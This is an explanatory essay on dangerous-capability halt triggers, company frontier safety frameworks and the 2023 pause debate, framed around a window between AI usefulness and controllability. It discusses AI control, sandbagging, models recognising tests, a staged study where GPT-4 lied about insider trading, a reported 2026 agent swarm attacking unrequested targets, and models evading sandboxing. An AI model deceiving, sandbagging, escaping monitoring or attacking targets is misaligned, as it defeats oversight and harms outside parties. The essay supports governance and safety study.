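# Dangerous capability thresholds and the window of useful yet controllable AI

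## Halt triggers and the window of useful, controllable AI

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of skill, in a field such as hacking or weapons design, above which an AI model could help cause severe harm. Since 2023, several AI companies have published such thresholds, along with the steps they promise to take when a model reaches one, mostly stronger safeguards. A few companies, and some people who would rather governments decide, propose to stop training more capable models once a model crosses the threshold. Under some of these proposals, researchers would then use that model to work on making its successors safe.

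A model capable enough to help with difficult safety research may also be capable enough to escape its users' control. If development halts at a level low enough to remove that worry, the frozen model may be too weak to help much. A proposal to halt at a useful yet controllable level therefore depends on such a level existing and on development stopping there.

### Alignment, halts and control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and misalignment as a propensity to use them in ways that conflict with those. Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went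 to the old place, because it had learned a goal that fitted the training data but was not the one the researchers intended.

A frontier training run is the process that produces a model at or near the limit of what AI can do. According to Bengio and colleagues, its first stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developers then refine the result with further training. Developers also run capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, such as solving a set of programming problems or carrying out a simulated break-in to a computer network. These tests can underestimate a model's abilities. The testers may fail to draw out an ability the model has (under-elicitation), or the model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real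 use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

A halt trigger is a measured capability level at which further training of frontier models must stop. It is a strict form of if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated step if a model reaches a stated level. In the company frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, OpenAI and Meta each have a "Critical" tier that works this way. OpenAI would halt further development until its safeguards and security meet a matching standard, and Meta would stop development. These commitments are voluntary and bind only the company that makes them, while other proposals would bind every developer.

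A research exemption is a rule that lets people use a model under a halt for safety and alignment research. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI labour will speed up capabilities research. If safety research has to proceed at human speed in the meantime, he argues, people will probably soon have systems they cannot control, unless they hold capabilities back for a long time. A halt with no exemption holds capabilities back, but it limits safety research to what humans can do before the halt ends.

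Using the frozen model is not simple, because its developers don't know that it is aligned. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that nobody can currently guarantee that highly capable systems will act as humans intend. AI control researchers start from that problem. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on control, told 80,000 Hours that the approach is to assume that the AIs are very badly misaligned and look for ways to use them anyway. Researchers hope that people can get useful work out of such models as long as safeguards prevent a catastrophe.

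Redwood Research argues in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* that companies can meet its standard of control for "early transformatively useful AIs" without a fundamental breakthrough. The word "early" limits this claim to models near the bottom of the useful range, and the same measures might not control more capable ones.

### The condition on the trigger

If we place every model on a single scale of capability, four quantities determine whether a halt with a research exemption can work.

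| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| U | usefulness level | the lowest capability at which AI labour materially speeds up alignment research |
| C | control limit | the highest capability at which existing safeguards would hold even if the model were misaligned |
| T | halt trigger | the measured capability level at which further training must stop |
| m | overshoot | how far past T a model may be by the time the halt takes effect, measurement error included |

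The window is the range from U to C, in which a model speeds up alignment research and people can still keep it from causing a catastrophe.

Now suppose that a halt has just taken effect. The model that set it off has reached T, and it may have gone past T by anything up to m. Since nobody knows exactly where between T and T + m it lies, the exemption has to be sound across the whole stretch. The model has to be useful even if it only just reached the trigger, which requires

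U ≤ T.

It also has to be controllable even if it overshot by the full amount, which requires

T + m ≤ C.

Put together, these give U ≤ T ≤ C − m. A trigger that satisfies both exists only if U ≤ C − m, or in other words if

C − U ≥ m.

So the window must be at least as wide as the overshoot. If it is exactly that wide, the only workable trigger is T = U. Any extra width leaves room for error in choosing T, which helps because nobody can measure U or C directly.

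Even if a window exists, a model can overshoot T before developers halt training. Training continues between evaluations, so a model can cross T the day after a test and keep improving until the next one. People then need time to confirm the result and act on it. Under-elicitation and sandbagging increase the overshoot, because the model was already more capable than its scores indicated. Bengio and colleagues note that company frameworks differ in the buffers they leave between evaluations and thresholds, and such buffers allow for m. Lowering T by a safe margin works even for a large overshoot, as long as T does not drop below U.

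Tests can also overstate a model's capability, an error that m, as defined, leaves out. This can happen when a model has trained on the questions that evaluators later use. A halt may then stop a model that is actually below T. That does not reduce control, but if T is close to U, the frozen model may not be useful.

Carlsmith describes a similar window, which he calls the "sweet spot", where frontier AIs are capable enough to radically improve humanity's handling of AI risk but, given the countermeasures in place, have no option of disempowering humanity. His lower boundary is more demanding than U, which requires only a material speed-up, and it covers more than alignment research, such as better forecasting of risks or help in negotiating agreements. But the two windows have the same structure and seem to lead to the same advice. If people can hold back AI development only for a limited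 time, a halt inside the sweet spot achieves more than an earlier one, because people can use AI labour during it. A later halt means working with systems that could already take over.

He is careful not to rely too heavily on this argument, because the supply of restraint may not be limited in that way. An early halt could make a later one easier by giving governments and companies practice and setting up the machinery. A plan to race ahead and stop at the last moment also invites doubt about whether anyone will stop. These seem like good reasons to be wary of setting T as high as the inequality allows, even for someone confident about where C lies.

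### How a halt can miss the window

In the worst case, U lies above C. There is then no window, whatever the choice of T, because any model capable enough to help is already too capable for safeguards to hold. Some critics argue that this is the actual situation because an AI able to solve alignment would also be able to rebel. Carlsmith treats it as a real possibility and notes that AI might become capable of disempowering humanity before it becomes capable of helping.

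*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no clear gap in time will follow the arrival of AI that can do expert-level AI research on its own. If models improve quickly, a window that spans a wide range of capability might last only a few weeks. In the condition above, fast progress does not change C − U but increases m, because the model gains more capability with each day of delay.

Even if the window is wide enough, the trigger can be too high, with T + m above C. The halt may then freeze a model that the safeguards cannot control. Carlsmith calls the region beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AIs are in a position to disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. Research under an exemption would then be safe only if the model were already aligned, even though the model is meant to help solve alignment.

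The trigger can also be too low, with T below U. The halt then holds and nothing dangerous happens, but the frozen model helps only with minor tasks, so alignment research proceeds at roughly the speed of the humans doing it. Such a halt may still be worth having, but its supporters have to defend it as an ordinary pause, without counting on a great deal of AI labour.

Two familiar objections to halt-and-research proposals can be restated for a particular trigger. One is that a model which has crossed the level may already be too risky to control. This amounts to T + m > C, and the remedy is to lower T. The opposite objection is that a level low enough to be safe leaves models too weak to help. This amounts to T < U, and the remedy is to raise T.

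However, people often mean these objections more broadly. Some may hold that *any* trigger high enough to be useful is too high to be safe, which is true exactly when U + m > C. Others may hold that *any* trigger low enough to be safe is too low to be useful, which is true exactly when C − m < U. These inequalities are equivalent, so both objections amount to the claim that the window is narrower than the overshoot. Moving the trigger up or down doesn't answer that claim. An answer has to show that the window is wider than the critic thinks, or find a way to raise C, lower U or shrink m.

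A partial workaround is to keep the triggering model locked away and do the research with its predecessor, the last model below the trigger. Its developers have had longer to study the predecessor, and the newer model's overshoot no longer affects the research. However, this works only if the predecessor has reached U. If capability rises in large jumps between models, the predecessor may be well short of T, and if T is only just above U, the predecessor will then be below U too. Someone also has to keep the newer model locked away.

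### Why one line is a simplification

All of this treats capability as a single quantity, as does Carlsmith's essay. A commenter on the essay called this an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. Carlsmith agreed that he had left things out and listed several, including the many dimensions of both capability and safety and the difference between developing an AI system and deploying it. He also listed the varying probability and severity of risk, which his model reduces to one sharp limit.

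The most awkward omission from halt triggers is probably the unevenness of AI systems. Bengio and colleagues call their abilities "jagged", strong on some hard tasks and weak on easier ones, which makes a single metric a poor guide. Companies accordingly set thresholds field by field. OpenAI's framework, for example, has separate ones for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. But a model that is dangerous in hacking and weak at research would set off a cybersecurity trigger while still below U, and the exemption would give researchers a model of little use to them. A model strong at research but poor at hacking, deception and the other skills it would need to escape might be both useful and easy to contain. Developers who can shape a model's profile therefore have some hope of widening the window, though how much is hard to say. Bengio and colleagues point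 out that loss of control would require several abilities in combination, and that abilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands well. A separate limit for each field could miss a dangerous combination.

U also depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith, writing in 2025, listed tasks that AIs already did for alignment researchers, such as evaluating other models' outputs during training and labelling the parts of a neural network by what they seem to respond to. Models passed U for these tasks some time ago. Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the proposing, running and analysing of experiments, requires much more capability. Even a model with enough skill might not help. Carlsmith worries that people may be unable to tell good alignment work from bad, and that a power-seeking model might sabotage safety work while doing other jobs properly. Either problem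 would raise the capability at which researchers see a real speed-up, or prevent one altogether.

C also moves, and the aim is to raise it. Better safeguards do this, and Carlsmith observes that AI labour can help build them. The window could therefore widen during a halt inside it, and a later trigger could be set higher than the first.

The frozen model may also become more capable after the halt. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as giving it more computing power to work through a problem or adding software that lets it plan and use tools. If a halt stops training runs but allows these techniques, a model that was safely below C on the first day could later exceed it, even with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets).

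## The 2023 debate on whether an early pause leaves models too weak to help

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that same month, so the proposed limit was in effect the best model of the day. The pause did not happen, but the letter gave people who already worried about AI a specific proposal to argue over, and in September the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate among them on whether a pause was a good idea.

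The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter calling for it. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. The harder disagreement was over whether an early pause would be wasted, because researchers would spend it working with models they could learn little from.

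### Belrose's case against stopping at GPT-4

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, opposed a pause because she thought it would break the feedback loop that alignment depends on. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they build it, see what goes wrong, change it and check again. Under a halt at GPT-4, alignment researchers could do this only with GPT-4 or weaker models, which Belrose thought people could already align pretty well. She didn't count jailbreaks, in which a user manipulates a model into producing something harmful, as evidence against this. She attributed them to a lack of robustness, which she considered different from alignment because a well-meaning human assistant can be tricked too. Jailbreaks aside, she found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned.

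Her evidence came from the years before 2020. Until GPT-3, she argued, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so the field had already been through a kind of pause. Researchers spent those years on theory, philosophical argument and a few toy experiments. Alexander reports her view that this work was worse than useless, because it produced ideas that still confuse people. One of her examples was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which she read as mostly assuming that people would program an AI's values by hand. Daniel Filan objected that the book also discusses AIs that learn their values. After a long argument in the comments, Alexander thought that some of Bostrom's theory was useful and that most of his practical speculation was outdated.

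The precedent seems weaker than Belrose suggested. Researchers in 2015 had no large language models, whereas researchers under a halt at GPT-4 would have had GPT-4 and years to study it. There may also have been more to find in it than she allowed. Several commenters, including Steven Byrnes and Rafael Harth, thought that training a model to behave nicely could produce one that says pleasant things to the people with power over it while having different goals. If they were right, GPT-4's good behavior did not settle whether it was aligned.

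Belrose had a second worry, about research exemptions, though she did not use the term. The methods she counted as progress in alignment also made models more capable. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the answers they prefer. If alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, a rule that stops capabilities research will probably stop much alignment research too, or else an exemption for alignment research will let capabilities research through.

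Belrose also expected trouble when the pause ended. Most proposals would not have restricted chip development, and the computing power a given sum buys had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years of pause and 256 times faster after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately and capability would jump. Models would then pass the intended threshold by much more before the next halt. David Manheim, who wanted a pause as a stopgap until international regulation was in place, complained that nobody in the debate was proposing to stop and then remove all limits. That answers the worry only if the regulation arrives, and Belrose thought it highly unlikely that enough countries would join.

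Researchers can experiment on a model or put it to work, and the usefulness level U concerns only the work it does. Belrose was talking mostly about experiments, and a model can be a good experimental subject long before it is any use as a research assistant.

### The surgical pause

If alignment researchers learn more from more capable models, a short pause is most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous. Alexander calls this the surgical pause. How long it should last depends on competitors, since a long pause gives them time to catch up. In Alexander's example, if the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the right length is 1.9999 years.

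A leading lab could do this alone by using its lead to do safety work. An agreement between countries or labs would provide more time, but the plan doesn't strictly need one.

The weakness of a surgical pause is that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how large the lead is. Supporters suggest being very conservative about both, and Alexander admits that this makes the proposal more a plea to be strategic than a worked-out plan. Caution also reduces the benefit, because the pause is meant to begin as close as possible to the limit of control, and each allowance for error makes it begin with less capable models.

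### A pause that a test sets off

An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab made a more definite proposal, a pause conditional on a test.

1. Regulators choose a level of riskiness and fairly standard tests for it, with some room for error.
2. Developers train new models and test each one. The author thought it important to judge a model's safety after training it, where a ban on anything above GPT-4 would judge it beforehand.
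3. When a model reaches the level, the developer must stop improving its capabilities.
4. Development resumes only once the developer has produced enough evidence that the risk will not arise.

The example trigger for a pause was autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. ARC Evals, a testing group that later became METR, had broken this ability into subtasks. A developer might have to pause when its model could do 80% of the required subtasks with 80% reliability.

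Like Alexander, the author argued first that a later pause would give safety researchers more powerful models. The other reasons for waiting were political. People should become more willing to stop as evidence of danger becomes easier to see, so a later pause might also last longer. Most people can agree not to build a system that is clearly very dangerous, and that agreement does not require anyone to give up what they are already doing. The author conceded that a flat ban is easier to explain, harder to game, and less likely to come too late.

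One commenter questioned that last point, expecting AI to pass quickly from useful assistant to something far beyond human control, and did not see why the right moment to pause had not already come. The author replied that a conditional pause could fail in two ways, apart from companies ignoring the rules. A model might escape during training or evaluation, before deployment, or it might deliberately underperform on the tests. The second risk mattered because the proposals of the time measured models' capabilities but not their alignment. The author thought both would be extremely difficult, probably beyond a human in the same position, and said there was a negligible chance that a model would manage either before it could pass 10 of ARC Evals' 12 tasks.

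This is a bet on the order in which abilities arrive. It looks riskier now than in 2023 because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. Recognising a test is a large part of what sandbagging requires, though it is not the same as deliberately failing one. The 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack is relevant to escape. It makes a late trigger look worse but doesn't refute the bet, since a trigger as low as the author's would probably have stopped development well before such agents existed.

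The commenter added that even if the test worked and the pause held, algorithmic progress elsewhere might let someone reach the same capability with less computing power. A larger safety margin would help, but then perhaps the pause should have begun already. The author preferred to keep testing the strongest models throughout the pause, tighten the limits as methods improved, and withdraw released models if users pushed them past the threshold. That rules out publishing a model's weights, since nobody can recall them. To reduce under-elicitation, the author suggested that at least three auditors test each model and split the fee according to how much performance each drew out of it.

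### Extending the pause to every developer

A conditional pause at one company does little if its rivals are about to reach the same threshold. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had co-written a paper on this problem, described a coordinated response in the Marketplace interview *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023). Developers would test their models for specific dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and all other frontier developers would pause too because their models might well have similar abilities. Pauses would have no fixed length, and there could be many as new dangerous systems appeared.

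To test whether a model can replicate itself, a tester might check whether it can set up a bitcoin wallet or solve a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Neither ability is alarming alone, and Schuett admitted that such tests are somewhat subjective. He worried about a model that could combine these steps, spread across the internet like a virus and become extremely hard to shut down.

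Schuett did not want to rely on developers' goodwill, and thought governments should eventually enforce pauses. In the meantime, several developers could hire the same outside auditor and write the duty to pause into their contracts with that auditor. This might also avoid breaking antitrust law, which a direct agreement between competing labs to stop work would probably do. He thought the main obstacle was the tests themselves, which only a few dozen people could run and which did not cover every capability that people worried about.

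Under coordinated pausing, developers need not fear losing ground by stopping. But the most advanced developer triggers the pause for everyone, so a company a year behind would have to stop with models that may be far too weak to be useful. Schuett did not say in the interview whether other companies could use the triggering model for research. If they could not, most of the field's safety researchers would spend the pause working with weaker systems, which was Belrose's complaint.

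### Whether GPT-4 was too weak, in hindsight

Three years later, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, supported this objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues for slowing the improvement of AI but writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He writes that models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks felt to him like doing human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

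He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express reports that he would also use the time for interpretability (the science of what happens inside a model), more testing and better-run operations. He proposes to gain that time by pacing development, which he says explicitly does not mean halting training.

Anthropic kept building stronger models after 2023, so when Amodei says that stopping then would have been pointless, he is also defending his own company's choice. He still has a point, because an attack by a swarm of agents on real targets gives researchers a kind of evidence that GPT-4 could not have given them.

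But researchers did learn from models of GPT-4's class and weaker. Belrose's own list of successes dates from September 2023 at the latest, so all of it came from such models. It included Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers against written principles, and critiques written by models to help people judge other models' work. Later that year Redwood Research tested control methods on GPT-4. Its researchers had GPT-4 try to hide flaws in computer code, and measured how well the weaker GPT-3.5, with a little help from trusted humans, could catch them. The test was useful even though GPT-4 posed no danger, because the researchers instructed it to misbehave. The same autumn Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. In some runs it traded on an insider tip and then lied to its manager about why. The scenario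 was staged and very different from the conduct that worries Amodei now, but it let people study a form of deception.

So the bacteria comparison seems too harsh, at least for work on methods. Biologists learned a great deal about genes from bacteria, though nothing about psychology. The objection is much stronger when applied to AI as research labour. GPT-4-class models could take over small tasks, but AI systems that ran alignment experiments largely by themselves came later, so a halt at GPT-4 would have been below U for that kind of research. It is impossible to say how much humans could have found out by studying GPT-4 for three more years, because the field moved on to newer models long before it had learned all it could from GPT-4.

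### The case against waiting

Even if later models make a pause more valuable, it may be harder to get one. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argues for pausing as soon as possible in *AI pause* (2026). She thinks nobody can time a pause precisely enough to stop at the last moment with the best possible models, because stopping takes time and capability keeps rising meanwhile. Like Carlsmith, she doubts that an early pause uses up a limited willingness to pause, and she thinks practice would make a second pause much easier. Others fear a public backlash if no disaster follows a pause, but Grace thinks the public largely dislikes AI and feels powerless, and that seeing institutions change AI's course would encourage people to act. She also disputes the claim that models aren't dangerous yet, saying that some already seem somewhat dangerous and that waiting to be sure means starting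 far too late.

Her readers disputed the value of practice. One doubted that imposing restrictions during the Covid pandemic had left societies better prepared to impose them again. Another gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely, since a pause with little visible benefit could discredit the idea. They also disagreed about how quickly a pause could be imposed. One reader took recent US government controls on Anthropic's model Fable as a sign that the government could shut down domestic development very quickly if it wanted to. Others answered that restricting a model's release leaves its developer free to train the next one, and that an international pause would need rounds of negotiation and might not start until two years after governments agreed to it.

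In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans. He sees money as the first obstacle to pausing at that level, because such AI would be so valuable that the temptation to continue would be intense and industry lobbyists would fight a halt.

The second is that AI able to speed up safety work can also speed up capabilities work, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure and AI tends to be best at measurable tasks. This also makes a halt harder to enforce, because inspectors will struggle to find the research if one person in a garage with the latest model can do what used to take a team of PhDs.

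He then considers a company that plans to use its lead to pause at the last minute, as in the surgical pause. Pausing would wreck the company's profits, and a rival might cause the catastrophe anyway, while continuing might kill everyone. Dickens doubts that managers under such pressure would assess the risk rationally. His last reason is that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would change society so much that a plan made beforehand might no longer fit.

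The second reason is the most damaging to a halt inside the window, because it applies to the ability that makes the frozen model useful. A research exemption would give many people a tool for capabilities research, and whoever enforces the halt would have to monitor how people use existing models as well as what they train. The argument doesn't show that an early halt is worth more, though. Dickens compares how hard the two halts are to achieve, and an easy halt that leaves researchers with weak models could still be the worse choice. *We're not ready* regards even slightly larger models as an added risk because people can enhance them after training, but it warns that a campaign to pause now might produce only a partial pause, binding in some countries and not in others.

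Dickens also offers a counterargument, that the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it starts taking people's jobs, and that this anger could create enough political will to outweigh the money. He hopes so, but doesn't think it is a reason to put off trying for a pause. The events of September 2026 give his hope some support, though the cause was fear of losing control, not unemployment. The Indian Express quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreeing with Amodei that the frontier needs pacing. Neither man asked for a halt, and Amodei opposes slowing down unilaterally while Chinese labs are free to advance. In a footnote, Dickens concedes that by the time governments have the support and rules they need, pausing "as soon as possible" may already mean pausing at human level.

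## How trigger levels are chosen in tripwires and company frameworks

The anonymous proposal of 2023 used autonomous replication as an example of a trigger but gave no general method for choosing one. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to supply a method. He calls a capability a tripwire if a developer whose model has it should have strong, possibly expensive safeguards in place. Reaching a tripwire triggers a delay in deployment or further development only if those safeguards aren't ready.

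AI companies had published most of the tripwires that existed at the time, with little explanation of how they chose them. Holden Karnofsky wrote his paper at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.

### Karnofsky's criteria and tests

He first requires that a model with the capability would add to the risks society already faces if it were widely deployed without special precautions. The precautions should also be hard to put in place, because a developer can adopt easy ones immediately, without an if-then commitment.

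Karnofsky looked for capabilities that posed a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He also wanted capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and could be described precisely enough to guide the design of a test. He therefore mostly considered what human experts can already do, and asked what would happen if a company could copy such an expert and let many people use the copies remotely.

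Six capabilities came out of this.

| Tripwire: AI that can... | How testers might check for it |
|---|---|
| guide a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help, and a control group works without it |
| bring several moderately resourced state weapons programmes up to the level of a top expert team of 2023 | People with second-tier expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
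| bring a moderately resourced state's hacking up to the level of the best intelligence services | Security experts use the model to attempt difficult attacks on partners who have agreed to take part |
| dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new software vulnerabilities | Vulnerability researchers get early access, and testers see how much faster they work |
| make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | Persuasion experts build a campaign around the model and compare it with traditional methods in a randomised trial |
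| do the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or otherwise dramatically speed up AI progress | The model attempts tasks from researchers' real work, and developers watch whether their models are improving faster than before |

Karnofsky is less sure of the two hacking tripwires than of the others. A pandemic can cost trillions of dollars, whereas the worst cyberattack he cites, NotPetya in 2017, cost about $10 billion, and AI might help defenders as much as attackers. However, the first model to reach OpenAI's highest threshold, GPT-6 Astra, did so in cybersecurity.

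He pairs the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that people could in principle run within a year or so. The companies' own tests were much easier. They might check whether a model could answer questions about biological weapons, but not whether it could coach an amateur through making one. A model that fails an easy test is clearly a long way from the tripwire, but the developer learns very little when a model passes.

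Limit evals are too slow and expensive to run on every model, so they are mainly useful as targets. Once testers have described one, they can look for cheaper tasks that any model would have to manage before it could pass. A model that fails those tasks would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

A model that passes might still be unable to cause the harm outside a controlled test. But there would be no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky thinks developers should then assume a strong possibility that it can. If developers used this rule to decide when to halt, T would be at the last point anyone can measure, and some halts would be unnecessary. The rule doesn't help when a model fails because the testers used it badly. Karnofsky recognizes this problem and wants experts to make a serious effort to find the most effective way of using the model.

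### The thresholds companies use now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also starts from the damage a model could do. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields. A model at High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

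| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities | finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
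| AI self-improvement | has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written down what adequate protection would be, so there may be no halt if it does this before any model reaches the threshold. Elsewhere, the framework sets a stricter condition, that the safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Either condition allows development to continue once it is met, so no level of capability is permanently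 off limits.

The company may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, while Astra was approaching the Critical level. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), from late October, still uses the April 2025 version to describe that level.

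According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped the commitment and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

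This makes the halt depend on where rivals are as well as on what the model can do, so the company might train past T even if T hasn't changed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) relies on a safety roadmap and on risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

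Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind commits to detecting when a model reaches one and to having a plan ready to mitigate the risk. The framework emphasizes mitigation, which may or may not slow training. The company has applied some safeguards before models reach these levels since at least its announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain fields.

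In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk points out that version 3.1 also merges misalignment and machine-learning research into one area of risk. Pairing them is sensible because the ability to do AI research is much of what makes a model useful, and misalignment is the reason to worry about using it. The newsletter criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

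### Harm and usefulness

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve company policies, defines a capability threshold as the point at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. The definition does not consider how much a model could contribute to alignment research.

Karnofsky does consider AI's usefulness at one point in his method. He writes that, in principle, the damage safeguards are expected to prevent should outweigh their downsides, including any delay to beneficial uses of AI. Those uses presumably include help with alignment research. But he applies this principle only to argue that the bar for damage should be high, and doesn't estimate how much a model at each tripwire could help with safety.

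A weapons trigger can therefore be anywhere in relation to U. A model that knows a lot of biology and explains it well might coach a novice through laboratory work but be unable to run a machine-learning experiment. Hacking is closer to research, though only loosely, since both involve writing code and persisting with long tasks. OpenAI places both Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheap model released in October 2026, at Critical in cybersecurity. Terra solved about half the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI still recommends Astra for the most complex coding. The two models would set off the same trigger but probably wouldn't be equally good research assistants.

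A hacking trigger is more informative about C. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get around sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) and monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk. Control is therefore a good reason to stop at a hacking threshold, even if the frozen model turns out to be a poor researcher. But a supporter of the research exemption still has to show separately that the model has passed U.

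A trigger on automated AI research is different because it measures nearly the same thing as U. Karnofsky estimated that the top teams working on frontier AI had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and that AI able to do their work could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. He counts this as a danger because capabilities might advance faster than anyone could prepare for them. But the research exemption is supposed to provide this same labour for alignment work.

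OpenAI's High level for self-improvement looks like a reasonable estimate of U. A model that gives every researcher a good engineer as an assistant would surely speed up alignment research too, so a halt at High would freeze the model just as it became helpful. However, OpenAI requires only stronger security at High and reserves the halt for Critical, where it says progress could become so fast that current oversight is no longer sufficient, including for keeping control of the AI system itself. A model at that level would be close to one beyond C. High is therefore in roughly the right place for a research exemption but has no halt attached, while Critical may be too high for a halt unless safeguards improve a great deal first.

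This kind of trigger still differs from U. The tests mostly concern work that makes models more capable. As Dickens argues, AI is likely to be better at that work than at safety research. A model could therefore set off the trigger while still being of little use for the harder parts of alignment. If measurement error also makes the trigger fire slightly too early, the halt will come before models reach the window.

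### Knowing when a research trigger has fired

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard trigger levels can be to measure. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes it as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Measuring that requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without the model, which testing the model can't provide.

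In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to estimate how fast capabilities were advancing at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreeing that AI is speeding up the company's research and that it is hard to say exactly how much.

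Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair worry, but such redactions would be a serious problem for a binding halt, since rivals and governments would have to stop or continue based on evidence they could not see.

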